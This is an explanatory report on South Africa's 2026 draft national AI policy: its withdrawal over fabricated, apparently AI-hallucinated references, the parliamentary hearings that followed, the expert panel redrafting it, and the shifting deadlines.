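- 2026/27: publish the guidelines, bring in rules for high-risk uses, draft rules for medium and low risks, adopt sector strategies, begin designing the institutions and secure their funding.
- 2027/28: carry out everything else.

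The first of these years ended on 31 March 2026, ten days before the draft appeared. The DCDT was therefore asking the public to comment by June on a policy that was due by March under its plan. Its February timetable had put the final policy in 2026/27, but nobody updated the plan before publication. Fasken, another law firm, told clients in *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* that the process was already in its second year. Webber Wentzel was still advising its clients on how to use the first year.

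The more serious problem is in the second year, when the state would introduce rules for high-risk AI while only beginning to design the bodies to enforce them and seek funding for those bodies. TechCentral noted that the draft attaches no figures to any of the new institutions. Existing regulators could have filled in, but they would have needed extra staff, and the draft has no budget for that either. The Citizen, in *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework*, found it unclear who would carry out the interventions.

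The DCDT had heard similar criticism in November 2024, when Timcke, Schroeder and Haller wrote in *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework* that the earlier framework needed clearer implementation plans. The 2026 draft was much longer, but it left most targets, deadlines and budgets to sector strategies that did not yet exist.

Lars Gumede, who founded the technology firm NowNow, wanted each department to have three to five clear, funded tasks. A list that short would also have been easier for MPs to check. He also told Khanyile that the country could not wait until 2028 to start funding local AI companies.

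### Verdicts on the substance

Most early reviewers liked the aims better than the design. Werksmans had a long list of objections but still called the draft "a creditable piece of policy work". Goldstuck (2026), in *SA's draft AI policy aligns globally but exposes gaps in digital inclusion*, praised its use of ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and of the voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. Companies that already follow these abroad would have less to change in South Africa. But he thought the DCDT had not dealt with the weak foundation for digital inclusion. The draft has pages of measures on this, including satellite internet and making internet access a socio-economic right, but lacks the funding for them.

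In an open letter before the withdrawal, which Currency summarised, the technology investor Stafford Masie wrote that South Africa "will not regulate its way into the AI economy" and should first build computing capacity, energy supply and incentives for local companies. The DCDT had proposed supercomputers, tax breaks and an AI Innovation Fund, but Masie was right that it specified the regulators in more detail than the investment. Even so, banks and hospitals already use AI systems built abroad, and the people these systems affect need protection whether or not South Africa develops its own AI industry.

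Opinions hardened after the fabricated references came to light. Rachel Adams of the research organisation Global Center on AI Governance defended the draft's substance in *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa’s AI Policy Moment*, writing that "much of this draft policy is very good". She particularly praised its treatment of inequality, human rights and redress, which many national AI strategies neglect. Her judgment carries some weight because her organisation compares such strategies worldwide, although she disclosed that its experts had helped to shape the draft.

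The columnist Phillip de Wet (2026), in *Hallucinations aren't the big insult in SA's draft AI policy*, argued that the document contained no policy because it presented every approach and chose none. He thought Zimbabwe had done better with a plan that set achievable targets and deadlines. He exaggerated the lack of choices, since a government could have decided differently on proposals such as the ombudsperson and the Superfund. But Adams herself says that a policy, unlike a strategy, defines rules and allocates authority, and the DCDT had left most of the decisions about both for later.

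## The fabricated references, the withdrawal and the May 2026 hearing

The withdrawn draft listed 67 references, at least six of them to articles that do not exist. News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) revealed this two weeks after the draft was published. By then the draft had gone through the department, the clusters and Cabinet. Polity reported that Malatsi later told MPs that internal checks had not flagged the references before News24 did.

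### How News24 checked the references

News24, a South African news site, reviewed the whole list. Some entries were public submissions or other documents not presented as academic work. Several of the rest cited journals that do not exist or articles that real journals never published.

For example, one entry gave page numbers for an article on the challenges of regulating AI, supposedly in volume 2 of the *AI Policy Journal*. News24 found no evidence that the journal exists and no article with that title in any major journal.

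Other entries named real journals, so News24 asked the editors. The DCDT had cited a 2022 article by A. Burman and K. Sewpersadh in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. Dominic Griffiths, the managing editor, replied that the journal had published no such article and had never published anyone called Burman. The managing editor of the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* confirmed that a cited article on AI and social justice did not exist. The editor-in-chief of *AI & Society* could not locate a third cited article.

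The editors' replies are the best evidence in the story, because editors know what their journals have published. News24 also asked Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, to help. He looked for three of the articles and concluded that they did not exist. An AI tool then gave him the same answer, but this adds little because AI tools can be wrong about which articles exist.

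A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. References follow a rigid pattern of names, title, journal, volume and pages, so a model can produce a convincing one for an article that doesn't exist. Researchers call this a hallucination. Anné Verhoef, who directs an AI centre at North-West University, told News24 that the models predict which sources would make a text look authoritative. One of the false entries cited a nonexistent article in volume 67 of the *Journal of African Law*, the journal's actual volume for 2023.

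A careless or dishonest person could also invent a reference like that, so the list alone did not prove that anyone had used AI. The evidence of AI use became much stronger in May, when the DCDT admitted that officials had used ChatGPT on the document.

### How many references were false

News24 wrote that at least six references were made up and that it could not establish the exact number. It printed five of them. But Malatsi told MPs that "up to a maximum of six" references came from AI hallucinations, according to TechAfrica News' *South Africa Hands AI Policy Over to Expert Panel After Draft Withdrawal* (2026). Setting a maximum was premature, because at the same hearing he asked the advisory panel to authenticate all the references, and nobody could yet vouch for the other 61.

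The law firm DLA Piper said at least 10% of the academic sources were fabricated. Six fabricated references are 9% of the full list of 67, but not all 67 entries were academic. If 60 or fewer were, six would be at least 10% of them, so the different figures may well describe the same six references.

### From "minor referencing discrepancies" to withdrawal

Before publishing, News24 asked the DCDT whether it had used AI and whether it could show that the articles existed. The department replied that it was reviewing the list. It called the problem "minor referencing discrepancies" and said the draft's substance, integrity and direction were unaffected.

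The department had a point on substance, since the case for an AI ombudsperson, for example, does not depend on an article in a philosophy journal. But readers could not tell what else in the document had gone unchecked. Fourie made this argument to News24, saying that doubts would now extend to the credibility of the whole text.

People outside government found the problem quickly once they could read the draft. Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* says that the organisation Article One wrote to Malatsi about problems with the draft on 24 April, and that News24's report followed the next day. After the withdrawal, Tyronne McCrindle of Article One argued in GroundUp, a South African news outlet, that AI must be governed in the public interest rather than left to opaque systems and corporate power.

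Malatsi first responded on X, saying he had asked the director-general to investigate and act against anyone responsible. Diko, the committee's chair, replied that he should withdraw the policy, have it properly reviewed without ChatGPT, and publish it again only when he could stand behind it. She accused him of looking for a scapegoat, "or should we say a scape-bot?" TechCentral reported that Dean Macpherson, the public works minister and a DA colleague of Malatsi's, called this grandstanding.

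Criticism also came from outside the ANC. Phumzile van Damme, a former DA spokesperson on communications who left the party in 2021, joined the calls for withdrawal. She argued that the department and the ministry had failed to do their checks and could not blame a junior official. She compared the affair to a case in Australia, where Deloitte had to refund the government over an AI-assisted report with fabricated citations.

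Malatsi withdrew the draft on Sunday 26 April. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility, which contradicted what his department had told News24 days earlier. According to SAnews, he thought the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He promised "consequence management", the South African government's usual term for disciplinary action, for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

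His decision looks right. Publishing a corrected list and letting the consultation continue would have saved the DCDT months, but the public would have been commenting on a text the department had not finished checking, and every later argument about the policy would have come back to the references.

### The ANC's demands and Malatsi's letter

On 28 April the ANC study group on communications, the party's MPs who follow the subject, published its *Statement on Minister Malatsi’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group demanded that Malatsi appear before the committee and asked for a full account of the internal review, including who was responsible for drafting and quality assurance and what discipline they would face. It also wanted the DCDT to commit to a redraft based on human expertise and genuine consultation. The group had been preparing its own public hearings on the draft,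 and the withdrawal made that work largely useless.

The statement blamed Malatsi and the "culture of diligence" in his office. It was fair to hold the minister responsible for a document he had published. However, ANC ministers sit in the Cabinet that approved the draft for release, and the study group did not ask what they had checked. The statement also described the policy as drafted by AI, but News24 had shown only that references were false.

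Malatsi wrote to Diko on the same day, asking to meet the committee "once the investigation and corrective plan have been finalised", but the ANC wanted him to appear at once. His department maintained that the letter reached Diko before the ANC published its statement, according to *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

The difference in timing mattered more than who wrote first, because a minister who appears during an investigation can decline to answer many questions on the grounds that it is still running. This is largely what happened in May. A hearing after the investigation would have allowed questions about its findings.

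On 30 April Jordan-Dyani, the director-general, announced that she had suspended two officials, whom she did not name. "The irresponsible use of AI tools compromised the integrity of the policy document," she said in a statement quoted in *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy* (Moyo, 2026).

Home Affairs had a similar problem to the DCDT's. On the same day, it suspended a chief director over apparent AI hallucinations in a white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, according to Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026). Cabinet had recently approved both departments' papers, which suggests that nobody along the way had the job of checking sources.

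Before he faced the committee, Malatsi acknowledged in the full Assembly's budget debate on 12 May that officials had used generative AI irresponsibly, and said that withdrawal had been the only way to reintroduce a credible policy. Malebo Kobe, an opposition MP, called the episode "a profound breach of trust" and suggested that a minister who had signed such a document should have resigned, Molefe reports in *Malatsi admits irresponsible AI use in policy drafting, vows tighter oversight*.

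### The formal withdrawal in June

Malatsi's April announcement ended the consultation in practice, but the notice inviting comments was still in the Gazette. Cabinet, which had approved the draft's release, then approved its withdrawal, SAnews reported on 5 June.

The formal notice, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), is two sentences long. In it, Malatsi withdraws the April notice and the draft "in its entirety". He signed it on 4 June and it appeared on 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments. The notice does not mention the false references or give any other reason.

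### The hearing of 26 May

The committee held its hearing online on the morning of Tuesday 26 May. Malatsi and Jordan-Dyani attended with Jeanette Morwane, a senior official who presented the plan for the redraft. According to the Parliament of South Africa (2026), the briefing was to cover the circumstances of the withdrawal, and the committee had asked the department to explain its implications, the next steps and consequence management.

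Malatsi spoke of "a massive oversight" and said that nobody had disclosed the use of AI in drafting the policy. Shaik Imraan Subrathie, the ANC whip who had signed the April statement, asked whether officials had used AI at any stage and whether a person had overseen it. Malatsi answered that there had been no red flags about undeclared AI. He took some of the blame, saying that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference" and that this was where his own oversight came in, according to ITWeb.

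Adil Nchabeleng, an MP for uMkhonto weSizwe, another opposition party, saw nothing wrong in principle with officials using AI and asked what guidelines the department had. Malatsi replied that officials must disclose their use of AI, and that the department also needed internal checks for cases where they did not. He said it had been unable to catch the false references because it lacked such checks.

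This answer is more useful than the talk of irresponsible AI use, because it identifies a failure that the department can fix. People also make up or garble references without AI, and an official who looks up every source will catch the false ones either way. Checking all 67 references would take perhaps a day or two.

### ChatGPT and the document from Chile

Jordan-Dyani told MPs that officials had used ChatGPT to edit the policy. The two suspended officials had acknowledged this only later, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. But she attributed the false references to a document from Chile, which officials had translated from Spanish into English and used as background for the draft.

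Diko asked Jordan-Dyani whether she meant that the suspended officials had taken and translated a Chilean document with fictitious references, and that those references had ended up in South Africa's policy. Jordan-Dyani did not confirm this and said it was part of the investigation, according to Joburg ETC's *Suspended officials and fake references*. She had earlier said only that "we're told" the document was from Chile.

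The Chilean document on its own is hard to believe as an explanation for the false references, although looking at foreign policies is normal and Chile has had a national AI policy since 2021. Of the five false entries that News24 printed, four have South Africa in the title and the fifth is about AI governance in Africa. A Chilean government document would be unlikely to cite an article called "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa", let alone several like it.

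An official may have asked ChatGPT to translate the Chilean text or adapt it to South Africa, and the model may have replaced the original references with invented local ones. That would mean ChatGPT did more than edit the text. This is a guess, but it would fit both the titles and Jordan-Dyani's account.

The department's account had already changed once. *Malatsi says there'll be consequences for those responsible* (Goba, 2026) reports that on 28 April Malatsi said an internal investigation had established that AI tools were used to draw up the draft, which led to the false references. A month later the department said ChatGPT had been used for editing and that the false references came from elsewhere. If ChatGPT only polished sentences, the policy proposals were the work of officials, but if it helped to write the draft, the panel had reason to check every factual claim as well as the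 reference list.

### MPs' complaints and the replies

The Citizen called the department's account "blunt", but ITWeb reported that MPs found the presentation too brief and complained that it dealt with remedies rather than what had gone wrong.

The complaint was fair, though the committee's invitation had asked about the way forward and discipline as well as the circumstances. In reply, Jordan-Dyani asked that the investigation finish first, and said the department would then share the outcome. She also told the committee that public service rules and labour law limited what she could disclose, Moonstone reported.

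Those rules are a good reason not to name the two officials or discuss the evidence against them before a disciplinary hearing. But they hardly prevent a director-general from explaining most of what MPs needed to know: who normally reads a draft policy, in what order, and what each reader is supposed to check.

MPs also worried that the two officials were scapegoats. The document had passed through several stages of drafting, review and approval, and they asked how two people could be the whole explanation. Jordan-Dyani denied that the department wanted scapegoats and said the aim was to instil accountability. She stressed that a precautionary suspension did not imply guilt. Malatsi accepted that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

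He had largely conceded the MPs' argument, but with no visible consequences for anyone senior. The department had suspended only the two officials. Jordan-Dyani had commissioned the investigation on Malatsi's instructions, although she ran the department whose checks had failed. An outside investigator reporting to the committee might have been more convincing.

MPs questioned the choice of advisory panel, asking how the department had selected the members, what they would cost, and why it had chosen a small panel over a colloquium with many stakeholders. Malatsi answered that the members would work without pay and that the department would cover only costs such as transport and venues. He said the department had wanted a group of manageable size with a balance of skills across academia, governance, technology and cybersecurity, and that the panel would not replace consultation with others.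 The department added that members had declared their conflicts of interest.

These replies dealt with the cost well and the selection less well. A balance of skills is a sensible aim, but it does not explain who drew up the list of candidates or whether anyone else was considered.

MPs also asked why a department with its own experts needed outsiders, and whether the panel was an admission that government could not lead policy in such a fast-moving field. Asked whether government had that capability, Malatsi said, "The truth of the matter is we don't," according to Moonstone. He hoped that officials would learn from working with the panel. His answer was awkward because, in the withdrawn draft, the same department had given itself the job of coordinating AI regulators and settling disagreements between sectors.

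Malatsi made a weaker argument when he told MPs that much of the draft's substance had not been widely contested before the fabricated references became known. Law firms had already objected to its overlapping institutions and vague risk categories, and Masie had attacked its priorities in an open letter. The draft had been out for only two weeks by then, and many organisations were presumably still writing their comments.

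### Who was to keep a "prominent role"

The Citizen quoted Malatsi as telling the May hearing that an internal drafting team would support the panel, "ensuring Parliament retains a prominent role in finalising the concept". If he said that, the officials' refusal to brief the same committee in November, which TechCentral reported, broke a commitment he had made six months earlier.

He probably did not. *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes the same passage as "it's important that the department still takes a prominent role in finalising that policy". This version makes more sense, since a team of officials would keep the department involved but not Parliament. It also reads like transcribed speech, while the quotation in The Citizen is smoother and looks edited. A recording of the meeting could show which version is accurate.

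MPs therefore cannot safely rely on this remark. Jordan-Dyani made a firmer promise that the department would update the committee on the investigation.

### An investigation with no published outcome

At the hearing, Jordan-Dyani said the investigation was in its final stages. The department had appointed an investigating officer and people to chair the disciplinary hearings, which she expected to begin within weeks. She wanted to finish within 60 days, in line with public service requirements.

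Under the public service's disciplinary code, officials on precautionary suspension keep their full pay, and the employer has to hold a hearing within a month or 60 days, depending on how complex the case is. The chair of the hearing can then decide on a postponement. The 60 days would have ended on 29 June if counted from the suspensions, or on 25 July if counted from Jordan-Dyani's appearance.

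ITWeb reported that the investigation was still under way on 15 June. No outcome appears to have become public by early December 2026. The department may have finished the process and treated the result as a private staff matter, or the hearings may have dragged on, as disciplinary cases in the public service often do. The public still does not know whether the two officials were found to have done anything wrong, where the references came from, or which managers approved the text.

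The department could answer the last two questions without naming anyone. Its silence since May is harder to defend because it had repeatedly promised to communicate the outcome of the investigation, and it cited the unfinished investigation when it declined to answer MPs that month.

### Malatsi's account in September

Malatsi returned to the subject in September at GovTech 2026, a government technology conference. Schutters reported him as saying that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback to the department from the first draft of the policy. A few days later, his admission became the headline of an article by Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

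Together, these remarks describe a ministry that repeatedly commented on the draft's contents but never examined its sources. This is believable, because ministers and their advisers read policy papers for the proposals and tend to assume that officials have taken care of the footnotes. It is also consistent with what he had said in May.

This defence works only in part. Nobody expects a minister to look up journal articles personally, and the department should have done the main check. But anyone paying close attention to the contents should at some point have asked what evidence supported them, and could have started by opening a few of the cited articles.

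The September account also did not settle how the false references had got into the draft. It explained why the ministry had missed them, which was already fairly clear.

### Rules for officials who use AI

Malatsi told MPs in the May budget debate that the department would enforce an internal policy on responsible AI use and review how it makes policy, TechCentral reported. Jordan-Dyani said at the hearing that officials would have to disclose when they had used AI, somebody would have to validate the output, and whoever used it in official work would be accountable for it. The department was also working with the National School of Government, which trains civil servants, on guidance for other parts of government.

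Mzekandaba reported that the framework had gone through the department's governance structures and was already in force, but Moonstone reported that the department had begun to develop it. Both may be true if the department had adopted general principles and was still writing the detailed procedures.

Neither Malatsi nor Jordan-Dyani wanted to ban AI, and they were right not to. Under a ban, officials who find ChatGPT useful would probably keep using it and stop admitting it. Requiring disclosure has a similar weakness because it relies on officials to be honest about their own work. The two suspended officials had not disclosed their use of ChatGPT while the department was drafting the policy. A disclosure rule might have prompted them to do so, or they might have broken it and kept their use hidden.

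The Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf), the country's official science academy, also called for disclosure after the withdrawal. Its AI steering committee recommended that government verify and clearly identify AI-generated content, and that human experts validate it. It also asked for independent expert review of policies informed by AI, clear accountability for the resulting decisions, and training in AI across government, schools and universities.

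Much of this overlaps with the department's plan. The academy's most valuable additions are its calls for traceable evidence and a record of the methods and sources behind a policy. With such a record, Jordan-Dyani could have shown the committee which official had added each reference, when, and from what document, and the argument about Chile would have taken a few minutes.

The academy's list is general, and a department could endorse all of it without changing much. A workable rule for references would be narrower. The person who adds a source would supply a link or a copy, and a second person would open it and confirm that it supports the sentence citing it. The five false references that News24 printed had no links, and none would have passed the second step. The rule would also catch real articles cited for claims they do not contain, which the search for fake articles could easily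 miss.

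## Who is redrafting the policy, and when it is due

DCDT officials are writing the redraft, and seven unpaid outside experts are advising them. Malatsi announced this panel in his budget speech on 12 May, as ITWeb reported.

### The seven members

Some lists of the panel have six names and others seven. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research body, gave six when it announced its own employee's appointment, because it left out the chair. The full panel is:

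- Benjamin Rosman (chair), a computer scientist who heads the Machine Intelligence and Neural Discovery Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits)
- Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist who directs an institute for data science and AI at the University of Pretoria
- Alison Gillwald, a digital policy researcher at Research ICT Africa and the University of Cape Town
- Heather Irvine, a competition lawyer who co-heads the technology practice at the law firm Bowmans
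- Tshepo Feela, a commissioner at the National Planning Commission, which advises the government on long-term planning
- Jabu Mtsweni, a cybersecurity specialist at the CSIR
- Lufuno Tshikalange, an advocate who works on data privacy and cyber law

The panel is strong on computing and law, but it has no trade unionist and nobody who runs a hospital or a school. Rosman seems aware of the gap, since he says in Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa's AI policy panel* that the process should also draw on industry, civil society and labour. Those groups will have to make their case through consultation.

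MPs asked in May how the department had chosen the panel and got no clear answer. A week and a half later, Rosman said in MyBroadband's *Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa* (2026) that Malatsi had picked the members himself and contacted each of them personally. This was quick, but it meant the minister chose the people who would review his own department's work. The members have reputations to protect, so they are unlikely to approve whatever he wants. Still, a short public call for nominations would have taken only a few weeks, and MPs would not have needed to ask how he chose the panel.

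Some members also have ties to the industry. Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, a South African AI company, and Rosman has been involved in it too. Rosman's institute received R17.5 million in research grants from Google in 2025, MyBroadband reported. These ties are relevant to the withdrawn draft's clauses about AI start-ups and foreign cloud providers. Few South Africans know the field well and have no links to it, so the ties are not a reason to exclude anyone. But the members have declared their interests to the DCDT, which could publish the declarations with the redraft.

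### What the panel can and cannot do

Mzekandaba reported the panel's terms of reference, which give it five tasks:

1. Assess whether the positions in the withdrawn draft are sound, well supported by evidence and in line with international practice.
2. Identify sections that the department should revise, expand or remove, and give reasons.
3. Recommend verified, published sources to replace the fictitious ones.
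4. Answer specific questions from the minister in writing.
5. Read the new text at the end of drafting and give a final opinion on whether it reflects the panel's recommendations and whether serious concerns remain.

For the first task, the DCDT also supplies a "framing document" that sets out the government's priorities and the policy's direction. The department therefore decides the policy's aims, though the experts can still say, for example, that a proposed regulator would not work.

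The government does not have to follow the panel's advice. Rosman told MyBroadband that "they are not obligated to do everything we say", and that the panel could not know all the political constraints. The government should have that freedom, because nobody elected the panel. If the DCDT publishes the panel's final opinion, readers will be able to see where officials overruled the experts, and officials will need good reasons for doing so. If the opinion stays private, the department could drop most of the advice and still benefit from the members' reputations. None of the five tasks includes publishing anything.

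The panel also had little time. The appointments took effect on 1 May, according to the CSIR, but on 26 May Malatsi said the first meeting was still to come. The department planned to do the main review in July and August. That is a lot to ask of seven unpaid people with demanding jobs, and may partly explain the later delays.

### The drafting team

The panel sends its recommendations to Malatsi, and a team inside the DCDT then rewrites the text. The department does not appear to have named the team's members. Jeanette Morwane was in an acting post when she presented the plan. The two suspended officials were presumably among those who knew the first draft best.

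The department is writing the policy, although Malatsi admits it lacks the expertise, and the expert panel may only comment. The main argument for this arrangement is that officials will have to carry out the policy and answer for it, and they will understand it better if they have written it themselves. They may also learn from the panel, as Malatsi hopes, if the experts sit down with them and argue over paragraphs, but they will learn much less from exchanging memos.

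The Presidency has since started a separate project, a national AI action plan that Ramaphosa promised within 90 days, according to Whitehead (2026) in *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days*. Counting from that report, dated 24 November, the deadline is 22 February 2027, before the redraft is due at Cabinet. An action plan normally sets out who will carry out a policy, by when and with what money, so it would be odd to finish it before the policy. The two teams will need to share their work, or Cabinet could receive a plan for institutions that the policy no longer proposes.

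### Repair or rewrite

The DCDT could have fixed the false references in a week, but it always intended to do more, and the extent of the planned changes has varied over time.

Malatsi told MPs in May that the new draft would be based on the withdrawn one, according to MyBroadband's *Deadline to fix South Africa's botched AI policy announced* (2026). The panel's terms fit this plan, since they include the question of which parts to keep. In June, Cabinet went somewhat further than a revision and called for a "rework" with national standards.

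By late July the plan sounded more ambitious. TechCentral's *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (2026) describes an approach in which the government would provide guidelines and leave each sector to write its own AI strategy. The withdrawn draft had also left most targets and budgets to sector strategies, so this is a smaller change than the headline suggests. The effect depends largely on who writes the strategies. Little would change if the health department wrote the one for hospitals, but if private hospital groups and software suppliers wrote it, the government would be moving towards self-regulation.

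The July approach could also conflict with Cabinet's request for national standards. The policy could combine the two by setting a short list of common rules, including the test for high-risk systems that the first draft lacked, and leaving the details to sector strategies. A shorter policy like this would probably not need all seven new public bodies, but the department has not said which it would keep.

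Rosman has said more about the policy's aims than its specific provisions. He told Wits University that the policy must protect people from real harm, encourage innovation and build national capability. His main worry is that South Africans will only consume AI systems built by others for other societies. He also wants the advice to start from core principles, so it is not just "a snapshot of what the technology looks like today". That is sensible for a document that may take another year or more to become final, but a policy with only principles would draw the same complaint as the first draft, that it decided too little.

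Rosman thinks AI will cost "ridiculous numbers of jobs" and that the policy cannot yet fully address this, according to *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair* (van Rooyen, 2026). This is a striking admission because MPs had raised job losses in February and the first draft had a pillar on growth and jobs. He is probably right that an AI policy cannot solve the problem alone, since retraining and income support belong to other departments, but the redraft could at least say which of them has to act.

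### The deadlines

The department has changed its dates at least twice since the withdrawal:

| Date of the promise | Draft at Cabinet | Public comment | Final policy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 (first draft) | March 2026 | 60 days after publication | 2026/2027 | ITWeb |
| 26 May 2026 | November 2026 | January 2027 | by 31 March 2027 | Mzekandaba |
| 21 September 2026 | by 31 March 2027 | no date given | no date given | Schutters |
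| 29 October 2026 | by March 2027, with a team deadline of 30 November 2026 | after Cabinet | no date given | van Rooyen |

The May plan's timetable was barely feasible. If the redraft had come out on 1 January 2027, a 60-day comment period would have ended on 2 March. That would have left about four weeks to read the submissions, revise the text and take it back to Cabinet before the financial year ended. Creamer (2026), in *Virtue of necessity*, described early 2027 as the deadline for finalising a new draft, which was a more realistic reading of the plan.

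Moonstone reported that drafting was supposed to take place in August and September, so the 30 November deadline put this stage two months behind schedule. The Cabinet date slipped by up to four months. Part of the difference is due to the text having to go through the clusters again, and to how little government business gets done in South Africa between mid-December and mid-January.

The redraft is about a year behind the original plan. Cabinet approved the first draft for comment on 25 March 2026, and the Gazette published it 16 days later. If Cabinet approves the redraft at the end of March 2027 and publication takes as long, the public will see it in mid-April. Another 60-day comment period would then close in mid-June 2027, a year after the first one was due to close.

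The date of the final policy is harder to estimate. Michalsons gives March 2027 as the original deadline, almost a year after the first draft came out. The same interval would now put the final version in early 2028. In February, officials hoped to finish about three months after comments closed. At that pace, the final version could be ready around September 2027. The policy would then be six months to a year late, and the regulations planned for 2027/2028 would probably be delayed too.

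In May, TechAfrica News wrote that the affair had set AI governance back by more than a year. That estimate is now close to correct, though it looked too high at the time, when the new comment date was nine months after the withdrawal.

### What was known by early December

There seems to be no public statement on whether the team met its 30 November deadline. Patel (2026), in *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley*, reports that Malatsi was in Silicon Valley with Ramaphosa's delegation in mid-November while the review and redrafting continued at home. The day after the deadline, Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*, still treated the policy as open to change.

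Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the DCDT has finished the draft, and the first public sign that it has may be a Cabinet statement in March.

By early December, newspapers had reported who was on the panel, what its tasks were, when Cabinet expected the text and roughly what officials had been planning in July. The draft, the panel's recommendations and the new list of references were still private. MPs had little more information than the public, since the officials had declined to brief them.

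MPs may have learned more from the press. Van Rooyen's article on Rosman and jobs came out on 26 November, two days after the news of the officials' refusal to brief Parliament. Rosman, who chairs the panel, is not a civil servant and can give his own opinions, so the officials did not contradict themselves. But if he can discuss the policy's limits with a journalist, he can presumably discuss them with MPs, and the committee could invite him to do so.

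### Speed and credibility

In May, Malatsi argued for using outside experts to make the policy credible, but he also told MPs that the department "must move with speed" to avoid a long policy vacuum. The later delay to March suggests that these aims conflicted.

Critics press him both to finish quickly and to redraft carefully. TechCabal's *South Africa delays AI policy to 2027 after citation scandal forces rethink* (2026) stressed that companies and public institutions were adopting AI rapidly without a national policy. In August, Malisa-van der Walt (2026), a researcher at Stellenbosch University, argued in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* that the redraft had to win back public trust. The science academy's request for independent review and traceable evidence also implies a slower process.

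Existing laws still apply during the wait, so "vacuum" is too strong a word. The delay mainly creates uncertainty. Michalsons said it and its clients were in "a holding pattern". A hospital that buys diagnostic software today, for example, cannot know whether it will need a certificate for that software in two years.

The redraft will go through the same clusters and Cabinet that missed the false references, so more time will not necessarily make the policy more credible. Checking every source would take days, and the panel's main review was supposed to take two months, so these safeguards explain only a small part of a year's delay.

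Moonstone reported that the DCDT had promised to involve other stakeholders before releasing the redraft for comment. Consulting unions, companies and civil society properly would make the policy more credible, but it takes months. If the extra time after November goes into this, the delay is worthwhile, because a second withdrawal could easily set the policy back another year.

Malatsi has not made clear when the redraft is due. In May he warned that Cabinet procedures and the rules on public comment would affect the schedule. He already knew about both when he promised November, so they do not explain why the date later moved to March.

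## The proposal for a dedicated AI Act

The committee was weighing a "proposal for a dedicated AI Act" in November, but the summaries from TechCentral and Whitehead do not say who made it, what it contained or how far it had got. No text appears to have become public by early December.

### Where the proposal may have come from

The committee itself is one possible source. In September 2025 it planned to adopt bills of its own, including one on online platforms "should government not move with the requisite speed", according to SAnews' *Moves to modernise communications legislation* (2025). Its other priorities were protecting the media and amending the Electronic Communications Act. Diko cited AI as one reason the old laws no longer fit, but she did not propose an AI Act.

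The proposal may also have come from Malatsi's own party, the Democratic Alliance. *Regulating and Leveraging Artificial Intelligence Under a DA Government* (2026), the party's July position paper, states that South Africa "urgently needs to enact the appropriate enabling legislation to regulate AI". A single MP from any party or an outside group presenting to the committee could also have raised the idea.

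The Act's contents matter more than its author, because a two-page amendment on automated decisions and a full code with its own regulator could both be called an AI Act. The full code would cost far more to draft and enforce.

### A proposal and an introduced bill

An introduced bill is easy to recognise. When the labour minister introduced the Employment Services Amendment Bill, the notice from the Parliament of South Africa (2026) gave the bill's number (B16-2026), the Gazette containing its summary and prior notice, the committee that would handle it, and its proposed classification as a bill that does not affect the provinces. Anyone can then find the text and object to a clause.

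The committee already has a similar bill before it. Malatsi tabled the Electronic Communications Amendment Bill, B12-2026, on 20 April, ten days after the draft AI policy came out, according to the Parliament of South Africa's *Have Your Say*. The bill covers network rollout, the sharing of unused radio spectrum, and roaming.

No AI bill seems to have reached that stage. "Weighing a proposal" suggests that MPs were still deciding whether they wanted a law, so companies have nothing to comply with or comment on yet.

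### How MPs can start a bill without the minister

Section 73 of the Constitution allows a minister, a deputy minister, a committee of the National Assembly or a single member to introduce a bill in the Assembly. A single MP would go through these steps:

1. Draft the bill, usually with help from Parliament's lawyers, and give notice of it in the Gazette with a summary or the full text.
2. Introduce it with a memorandum on its aims and costs.
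3. Persuade the relevant committee to vote that a law on the subject is desirable.
4. Take it through public comment, clause-by-clause work and votes in both houses, like any other bill.

Cabinet does not have to approve such a bill first, according to Acts Online's *Parliamentary Update* (2025). The majority also cannot stop an MP from introducing one. MPs used to need the Assembly's permission, but the Constitutional Court struck down that rule in 2012 in a case that the opposition MP Mario Oriani-Ambrosini brought against the Speaker. A committee still needs the Assembly's permission to introduce a bill, but its bill starts with the support of most of the members who will work on it.

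Small parties freely introduce bills through individual members. In May 2026 ActionSA, which won six of the Assembly's 400 seats in 2024, introduced three on one day, including one to abolish deputy ministers.

Getting a bill passed is much harder. In September 2025 the Assembly had 13 bills from individual MPs before it, four of which had already lapsed once, at the 2024 election. The best-known success is a 2018 law on parental leave, introduced by Cheryllyn Dudley of the African Christian Democratic Party. It took three years from introduction to signature, even though the change was fairly narrow and most people liked it.

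An AI bill that Malatsi opposes could struggle to win a majority in the Assembly. A bill needs a majority of the votes cast, with more than half of the members present. The 2024 election gave the ANC 159 seats and the DA 87. If every member voted, the ANC would need 42 votes from other parties. The Economic Freedom Fighters have 39, three too few, so the ANC would need votes from uMkhonto weSizwe, several small parties or the DA.

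MPs also cannot introduce bills that impose national taxes or levies, or that appropriate money, because section 77 of the Constitution reserves these for the finance minister. For example, an MP could propose a fund to compensate people harmed by AI, but not a levy on AI companies to pay for it.

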